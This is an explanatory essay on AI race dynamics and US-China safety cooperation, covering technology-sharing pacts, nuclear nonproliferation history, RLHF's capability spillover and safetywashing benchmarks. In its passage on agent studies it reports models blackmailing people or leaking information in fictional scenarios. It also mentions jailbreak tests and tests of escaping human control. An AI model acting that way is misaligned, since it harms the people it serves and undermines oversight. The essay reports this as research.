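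The leader could offer money instead, but its lead would then grow with every discovery until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would quit the deal earlier, and a leader that expected it to quit would stop paying earlier still. By the same reasoning, the deal may never start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a breach itself by resuming the race. Stafford and Trager do find settings in which only money works, but technology has the advantage when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off.

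The pact can also survive some secrecy. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it has to pay for the work and risks a failure that exposes it. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is many rounds away, or if failures are likely or costly. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it agrees to hand over one unit on a fixed schedule. If the leader has a run of bad luck and the laggard catches up, the leader has nothing left to give, and the deal collapses because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

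In each version, only one side lacks information, whereas real rivals would probably both lack some. AI companies often keep their strongest models private for a while, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that rivals learn of a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

### The nuclear record

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves part of the credit, and they see the Goldilocks effect in its negotiations. In their account, the nuclear powers made concessions because several states were close to building a bomb, and most other states joined because they were far enough from building one that civilian help was worth more to them.

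This fits the history, but so do other explanations. Many of the capable states were American allies protected by American nuclear weapons, as Stafford and Trager acknowledge. They also discuss the historian Dane Swango, who argued in 2014 that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. But he reports that allies and non-aligned states refused to join unless they got something in return, so American intentions matter less than what other states demanded. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to require that recipients join nonproliferation agreements. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons concluded in 2020 that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the NPT.

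India also shows how the bargain can fail. It made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In Stafford and Trager's model this can't happen, because the race ends once the leader has the transformative technology. This difference seems more serious than they suggest. They regard it as a simplification that leaves the basic strategy intact, but after the United States got the bomb in 1945, building one was still worth a great deal to the sixth or ninth country to do so, and civilian help could bring a country closer to it. According to a 2004 UN report, at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice.

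Several statistical studies support this concern. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2014), examines the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice for peaceful nuclear work. Stafford and Trager cite it, along with studies by Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann, as evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them.

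This correlation could arise because help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more tempting, or because governments that already want a bomb are keener to ask for help. Even if help does encourage weapons programmes, the bargain as a whole might still reduce proliferation, since Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT lowers the chance that a state starts one. Suppose membership halves this chance and civilian help then raises it by half. A member that receives help would be at 75% of its original risk, but at higher risk than a member that receives none. Measuring the bargain's overall effect would require knowing what would have happened if nobody had offered it, which no data set can show.

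*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports that most scholars want some nonproliferation regime, but that there is a robust debate over whether the one built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the regime failed to stop several countries, but calls it one of the world's last points of stability. He also criticizes Iran, which enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while denying that it intended to build a bomb.

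### What countries could trade in AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that a leading AI state could offer: resources such as computing power and expertise, access to finished systems, and a share of the money that AI earns. The state could make any of these conditional on the recipient following safety rules. The paper's examples of useful applications include systems that search public health data for signs of a dangerous outbreak and systems that defend computer networks.

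Belfield would build the bargain on computing power. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published by LawAI, similarly combines domestic regulation with a promise to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Belfield thinks suppliers have more control over chips than over nuclear equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The United States tried to use this control in January 2025, when it capped chip exports to most countries, but it later withdrew the policy. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, notes that smugglers have still brought advanced chips to China.

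Stafford and Trager's model gives a reason to distinguish between these payments. Online access to an AI model resembles money, because the leader can cut it off at any time and the user learns little about how to build a rival system. A laggard that gave up its own research for such access could become dependent on the leader and unable to resume the race. Dennis and colleagues also see a danger that the leader will go back on its word. Chips are harder to take back after delivery and preserve the laggard's threat to resume the race, so a leader may not want to send them.

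Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may also start the race it was meant to prevent, by narrowing the gap and drawing in a laggard that would otherwise have stayed out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds in a related model that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not pursue a risky technology unless it catches up. Under the pact, the leader avoids narrowing the gap by releasing old discoveries only as fast as it makes new ones. A large delivery of chips would not have that safeguard.

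These trades suit countries that are well behind the leaders. Some recent proposals for the United States and China rely on mutual restraint instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, while people keep today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Semafor covered in 2026, would have both countries pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Neither country would compensate the other for stopping, though Plan A would make research transparent, so each could learn a good deal from the other's work.

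### Why restraint in AI is harder to check

Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to below 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%, so the permitted and forbidden uses differ physically, even if a country like Iran can move a long way from one towards the other. General AI models have no comparable scale, because the same system can summarise medical research, write software and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. A country leading in AI could share narrower tools, such as one that only reads medical scans, but these would give other countries less reason to give up frontier research.

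AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no scarce input like plutonium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, China may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Belfield replies that although a finished model may be intangible, training a frontier model requires a vast, expensive installation that inspectors could monitor. He accepts that his proposals would be much less appealing if algorithms improved enough or developers could spread training over many sites.

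According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A assumes that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. If so, finding the chips may be manageable. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing without seeing trade secrets or military work.

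The article in AI Frontiers also argues that the strategic value of AI rises continuously with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't. This is a problem for Stafford and Trager's pact as well, because if most of the value comes from ordinary advances, the leader in their model won't share its technology, whatever the size of its lead. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its inventor a lasting advantage, which would restore the high stakes that the pact needs.

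A pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement by how much the first country to break it would improve its chance of winning. That advantage may grow even while both sides comply, because they keep installing chips, which would let a secret project advance faster. In an illustrative calculation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan finds that a voluntary pause can last until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to matched, verified safety research, the limit moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead moves it to month 31.8. All three limits are shorter than the five years that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

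Plan A proposes making new computing power easy to destroy if the deal collapses. Each country could control kill switches in the other's new data centres, or they could build the centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Pakistan feared that American locks contained a hidden switch of this kind. The United States and China would have to install theirs knowingly and trust that nobody would use them while the agreement was in force.

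## Training from human feedback: a published safety method that also raised capability

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two competing laboratories, together published the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 and asked for nothing in return. Within about six years, companies in the United States, China and France had trained commercial models with RLHF or a close relative. It made models more truthful but also far more useful, and safety researchers still disagree about whether that sped up a dangerous race. Bucknall and colleagues count capability spillover among four risks of cooperating with a rival, and give RLHF as their example of it.

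### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. This works well when engineers can write down the reward, such as the score in a video game. For a task like clearing a table, any formula they write will probably leave something out, and the program may learn to satisfy the formula without doing what they wanted.

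Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to the worry that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human values. They also noted that overcoming it could greatly expand what reinforcement learning is used for, so the capability benefit was in view from the start. Their method has three steps, which repeat throughout training:

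1. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the program to earn high scores from the reward model.

If clips A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

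$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. If the person picks A, the reward model's penalty is 0.31, the negative logarithm of 0.73, and if the person picks B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

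The reward model saves a great deal of human labour. Some programs need thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to judge all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues needed judgements on less than 1% of the program's behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated the cost at about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing.

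The paper also reported what went wrong. In one set of tests, a computer replaced the person and picked the better clip by the game's real score. When it did this only at the beginning of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on and on. Engineers elsewhere could read that the comparisons have to continue during training instead of discovering it themselves.

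Academic researchers had been training programs from human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues published their algorithm, which they describe as following the same approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks using a practical amount of human feedback.

### From video games to chatbots

After its first round of training, a language model predicts how a text will continue, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers from the model. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then trained a reward model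 to predict the rankings, and finally trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. For the largest model, imitation and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

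InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, though it was no less biased. But when a prompt asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3, and it usually followed harmful instructions. Training had made the model better at following instructions, which helps safety only if the user means well. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that this trade-off is common, because techniques that give people fine control over an AI system are also available to those who want to misuse it.

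Whether RLHF raised capability depends partly on what counts as capability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's average score on a set of multiple-choice exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Some scores rose, such as on the quantitative part of an American graduate admissions test (57.5% to 67.5%), and others fell, such as on a mathematics exam for school-leavers (91.4% to 86.2%). So RLHF added little knowledge on average, and mainly made it easier to use what the model already knew. But a company that can satisfy customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size has also gained a lot of capability, because it can do the same work more cheaply. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models.

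That gave every competitor a commercial reason to copy the method. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Anthropic, whose founders included several former OpenAI researchers, used RLHF for Claude. In 2023 Baidu and Alibaba used it for Chinese chatbots, and Meta used it for Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. The method also became simpler. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists several successors, including direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The French company Mistral used this simpler method in 2023.

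No government had to approve these transfers. Baidu's engineers didn't need to work alongside OpenAI's, because a company with skilled engineers and its own language model could gain the necessary experience in-house. In these respects, RLHF resembled the early permissive action link more than the later one.

### Did it speed up the race?

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, gives the fullest defence in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He describes RLHF as a basic solution that researchers had to try before they could work productively on harder problems. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail with more powerful systems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same machinery.

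He also thinks the harm was small because RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He adds that withholding a useful method may only postpone progress, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then investment would jump. In a footnote, he makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

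Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but was probably happy to accept it once Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023.

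They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make the method responsible for at least four to eight weeks. He worried even more about the number of companies that had joined the race, and thought that regulation would be harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI.

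These are guesses by two well-informed people who had no way to measure the effect, but part of their dispute is about evidence. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, and pointed to comparisons in which RLHF gave modest improvements over such imitation. Habryka replied by citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users in early 2023 and which, according to an outside guess, had not gone through RLHF. If that guess is right, RLHF made the difference between a product that a large company could sell and one that embarrassed it. The InstructGPT experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its headline comparison is with a GPT-3 that had received neither kind of training.

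They also disagreed about whether someone else would have built it. Habryka pointed out that no laboratory focused on capability had set up its own RLHF programme before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. The academic work before 2017 supports Christiano, and so does the number of other cheap ways to improve a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds other than RLHF, including better prompts and access to tools, and found that most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Companies looking for such gains would probably have found RLHF too, though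 nobody can say how much later.

But this defence also reduces the credit the early work deserves. If others would have built RLHF a year or two later, publishing it did little harm, but the world would also have got most of the benefit without the early work. The remaining benefit is the head start it gave to research on harder problems. Christiano concedes that this was worth less than he had hoped, because methods such as debate turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he expected. He calls this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact.

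### Testing whether safety scores measure capability

RLHF is one method and may be unusual. *Safetywashing* examines the whole field by testing whether models that are better in general also score better on safety tests. The researchers, led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability in areas such as mathematics and common sense. They used the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models, about 71%, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

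| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
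| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its score on these by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Small changes in a test can matter a lot. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% because it rewards a model for being right as well as for knowing when it might be wrong.

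These results help a funder decide which scores to reward, but they are weaker evidence about spillover, where safety work makes models more capable. They show that more capable models do better on some safety tests. A developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to reject a list of popular myths, without improving it at anything else, and TruthfulQA would still correlate with capability across models. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either, since the test may simply be a bad one.

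The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and newer studies support only part of it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed the results from 48 of them. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. Refusal of harmful requests was an exception, as it correlated strongly with refusal of harmless ones. Results were similar for models from before and after October 2024.

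They also found that tests scored in the same way tended to rank models similarly, even when the tests were supposed to measure different things. Whether another AI model did the scoring was a better predictor of the similarity between two tests than their subject was. This is a reason to be careful with any such correlation, and some of those in *Safetywashing* may come from the format of the tests.

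Evidence on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, is less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with more academic knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%), but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44% between knowledge and good behaviour). The second correlation shrank to −16% when the comparison was extended to 40 models. In another comparison, scores on two safety tests seemed to move in opposite directions across seven models (−64%), but the relation disappeared with 18 models (2%). Even the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a small sample for estimating a moderate correlation, so its figures near the top and bottom of the table are more reliable than those in the middle.

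### Which safety work is likely to spill over

The following ranking combines these measurements with arguments about how each kind of work could help a developer.

| Kind of safety work | Likely spillover | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | High | The InstructGPT experiment |
| Truthfulness, and supervision of tasks that people can't easily judge | Probably high | Close correlation with capability; accurate models are more useful |
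| Interpretability (study of a model's internal workings) and forecasting of new abilities | Uncertain | Arguments and a few reported cases |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Low | Weak or negative correlation with capability |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Low | It takes abilities away |
| Incident reporting, access controls, checks on computing power | Very low | They leave the model unchanged |

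Only the first row is based on an experiment in which researchers applied a safety method and measured how much more useful the model became. The second relies on correlations that run in the other direction. The last two rely on common sense, and *Safetywashing* warns that common sense is a poor guide to how safety tests behave.

There is somewhat more evidence on jailbreaks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general capability gains would predict. This suggests that developers can work on such weaknesses separately from capability. But a safeguard that adds no ability can still make a model easier to sell, as Habryka's Bing example suggests, and Bucknall and colleagues note that safety advances may make a system more suitable for deployment. A country worried about a rival's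 military use of AI could care more about that suitability than about slightly higher exam scores.

The middle of the ranking is the hardest to judge. Engineers who understand why a network works can use that knowledge to check it or improve it. In the *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities, one respondent similarly worried that a method for forecasting when new abilities will appear could help developers produce them.

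### The dispute over publishing

Most of this debate took place on online forums in 2023, and much of it concerned interpretability. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued for publishing so that other researchers can build on the work and find its mistakes, except when the work advances capability more than alignment. The post acknowledged that this is often hard to predict. One commenter thought prediction was close to impossible, because anything that explains a network well enough to align it would help to improve it about as much, and people might not learn which effect was larger until years later. Some participants wanted researchers to discuss even their ideas only in private with people they trusted.

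One commenter on *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* took the opposite view. The commenter knew of no case in which interpretability had improved a model, and argued that safety researchers would achieve little by keeping their work secret while so many others published capability research. The first claim no longer holds, because RAND has since pointed to a few cases in which interpretability research led to more efficient designs. The argument about secrecy is still a good one for publishing safety work with small spillovers into capability. It is weaker for a method like RLHF, which was worth more to OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in model size.

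The companies deciding what to withhold also have their own interests, a problem with secrecy that the early debate mostly overlooked. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several reasons for a laboratory to keep a safety finding private. The laboratory may want the capability gain for itself. It may have found a safeguard that it considers too expensive, and fear criticism for not using it. Or it may have discovered a problem that it can't yet solve. A laboratory could describe any of these decisions as caution about capability, and outsiders who haven't seen the research couldn't tell whether that was the real reason.

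*Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique makes misuse easier. This would take little effort and would at least make researchers state their reasons, but RLHF shows how limited such a forecast can be. In 2017 the available results were from simulated robots and Atari games, and Christiano's first attempt that year to apply the method to language models didn't look promising enough to scale up.

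## Which areas of AI safety research rivals can share

RLHF shows how hard it is to predict where a single safety method will lead. Governments can make a broader choice by deciding which subjects to work on with a rival. In April 2025, Bucknall and 21 colleagues assessed four subjects proposed for such cooperation: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They concluded that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

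Existing safeguards give researchers little help with this choice because they don't compare how much different AI safety projects would reveal. Universities check foreign partners against sanctions lists, export rules cover items such as encryption software, and an American government committee reviews foreign investments.

### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues judged each subject by four risks:

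- Joint safety research may make AI systems more capable everywhere. A country that wanted such gains for itself would rather not share the work.
- It may help the rival in particular, either through its results or through the knowledge and equipment the rival gets to use along the way. This matters most to a country that believes it is ahead.
- It may expose secrets about other sensitive technology. To estimate what an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
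- It may give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use, or by misusing shared computers.

Sharing research can improve AI everywhere or help a rival catch up, and one can happen without the other. If two countries jointly discover a better training method, both advance and the gap between them stays the same. If the leader explains a method that only it knew, the gap shrinks, but the most advanced systems are no better than before.

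The table gives the ratings.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Gain for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

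### Why verification and protocols come out best

Verification checks a claim that somebody has already made. If a developer states that it trained a model on a particular set of data, a verification method uses the model and the data to confirm or refute the statement. This is less intrusive than finding out what an unknown model was trained on. Because verification starts from a claim, the two sides can agree beforehand which facts they will check, and neither has to learn anything else about the other's models. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew how much detail the others would see.

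Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, is a partial exception. Attempting the proof can uncover properties of the system the developer didn't know about. These methods don't currently work on language models, so the danger is mostly in the future.

The ratings for exposing secrets and creating openings for harm are slightly higher. A check built into a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count hardware will also see how its owner protects it. A partner could also plant a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also see a benefit in building them jointly, since each country is more likely to trust a tool its own engineers helped make.

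Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident with rules on what to report and to whom. Rivals can write these rules without access to anyone's models. The rules mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak and little that could make a system stronger. Both countries also have existing material to build on. Western developers have published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies were the first to sign a set of voluntary commitments from a think tank under China's industry ministry.

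The main danger with protocols is political, because governments and companies use international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors pushed standards through a UN telecommunications body that China then enforced on foreign companies, though they regard this as an exception. Work on some protocols could also expose secrets. Two countries could agree on general standards for protecting model weights from theft, but if they compared their actual defences, each would learn how to get past the other's.

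### Why tests for biological and cyber danger are hardest to share

Infrastructure here means the equipment and software that safety researchers use. An international computing cluster, for example, would let them run experiments on large models that few universities can afford. The same machines could train a dangerous model, and a partner with access could tamper with them, though joint use makes it easier to notice what a partner is doing. A software platform for running tests, like Britain's Inspect, carries much less risk than a cluster, so the single rating for infrastructure covers very different levels of risk.

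Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. One kind is the uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. If the task is a step towards making a biological weapon, the study is hard to share because its designers have to know which steps are difficult for an attacker, and that knowledge is itself dangerous. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so can be used directly to make a model stronger. Anyone who wants a model with that ability can also use the score to measure progress. Tests of skill at cyberattacks have the same problems.

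In the table, infrastructure rates slightly worse than evaluations because it gives a partner more openings for harm. But the owners of a shared cluster can limit who uses it and record what those users run, while a test for biological danger doesn't work without some of the knowledge that makes it sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure environments that keep the test questions private. Ideally, the testers would never see the model's weights and the developer would never see the questions. This protects both sides while a test is running, but it doesn't help two countries that want to design a test together.

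### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues give a reason for each one, but they didn't measure how much any past project had leaked or raised capability. They say their list of areas isn't comprehensive, and they don't claim that the four risks are complete. None of the 22 researchers lists a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese official might worry more than they do about foreign inspectors in data centres, and less about some of the tests.

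The comparison is also a little uneven. The low ratings for verification and protocols are partly based on the assumption that partners will avoid the sensitive parts, while the ratings for evaluations include biological and cyber tests. Partners could avoid those too and test for false or biased answers instead. If all three areas were rated the same way, verification would probably still do well, because most of its methods leave the model unchanged, but its advantage over carefully chosen evaluations would be smaller.

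Bucknall and colleagues say they didn't study the benefits of cooperation in each area. This is the biggest gap, since a low-risk project may also achieve very little. Verification research, for example, is useful mainly when there is an agreement to verify. Sheehan (2026) studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he says that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, so he wants each country to make its own systems safer while learning what it can from the other. He thinks one of the most valuable results would be sharing approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control, an area close to the bottom of the ranking by risk.

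Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it. He would share techniques that help safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure either percentage with much confidence, and a small gain in designing pathogens would matter more than a small gain in writing essays. If technical exchange proves too risky, he suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

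*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. Its first example is a carefully defined risk threshold, such as the point at which a model's ability to assist cyberattacks becomes unacceptable. The document came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025 that had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part as individuals.

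The document separates warnings about dangerous capabilities from methods for drawing them out. A country that discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide has good reason to warn others so they can prepare, but methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. This distinction is more useful to a negotiator than a single rating for all evaluations, because the two countries could exchange findings and keep their methods secret. However, they couldn't then check each other's findings, and a rival might dismiss a warning it couldn't reproduce.

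The corresponding passage in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* moves closer to Sheehan's position. It calls better tests of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest that may become critical within months, and drops the earlier warning about sensitive methods. By then several developers had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. As models come closer to being dangerous, good tests become more valuable, but the knowledge in them does too.

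The Singapore documents do not independently support the ranking, because both cite Bucknall and colleagues on which areas are suitable, and five of that paper's 22 co-authors (Siddiqui, Mindermann, Barez, Bengio and Trager) also contributed to the 2025 text. They do show that Chinese researchers agree such areas exist. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that American and Chinese experts have already discussed loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and the meaning of terms. So experts from the two countries can discuss even the most sensitive subjects, though perhaps not the tests themselves.

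### The case for avoiding technical subjects

In a January 2025 commentary, RAND suggested that the "safer bet" might be to avoid technical cooperation with China altogether and talk about risk management and incident reporting instead. The two countries could compare the American government's risk management framework with one from a Chinese industry alliance, discuss which AI abilities should count as red lines, or exchange lessons on how to run an AI safety institute. Bucknall and colleagues would classify most of this as protocols, so the two assessments largely agree on these topics, but they differ on verification, which requires engineering research.

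RAND argues against rivals cooperating on technical safety work because some safety methods, such as RLHF, also improve capability, but a method for counting chips would not. The stronger objections to cooperating on verification methods like this one are the risks of leaks and backdoors, which depend on how the partners set up the project.

RAND's seatbelt argument, that China would use AI more widely if it were more reliable, is harder to answer. Wider use would make China a stronger competitor, and if the systems were still not safe enough, a failure could start a military crisis. RAND admits that talks on non-technical subjects could also lead to wider use. A good incident-reporting scheme makes an industry more reliable without anyone revealing code. So a government that takes this objection seriously can't resolve it by limiting cooperation to protocols.

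Verification research is less likely to strengthen a rival's AI. Proof that a training run stayed below a limit makes an agreement between the two countries easier to keep, but it doesn't make the resulting model more dependable or give generals a reason to put the model in a weapon. A government that fears a more capable or more reliable Chinese AI industry should therefore, if anything, prefer verification research to incident reporting, even though incident reporting looks more harmless.

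RAND argues, based on the history of permissive action links, that early contact with Chinese experts could make deeper cooperation possible later. It also argues that China's lack of a single national safety institute at the time was not an obstacle, because several Chinese organisations were doing similar work.

### How much American and Chinese researchers already work together

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. But most of the American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

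*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a machine learning model to identify about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. About 30% had an author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. Among the most cited 10%, the shares were 44% and 18%. The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it probably understates China's share. It also uses a very broad definition of safety, so many of these papers may have little to do with the risks that governments would want to discuss.

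Joint work has recently grown more slowly. In a separate comparison, ETO found that the number of joint American and Chinese AI articles rose by only about 3%, well below the growth of earlier years. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that about 3% had authors from institutions in both countries. The same analysis found that Meta's Llama models were central to more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and that more than 60 papers with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen models. Researchers in each country therefore use a good deal of the other's technology without any joint project.

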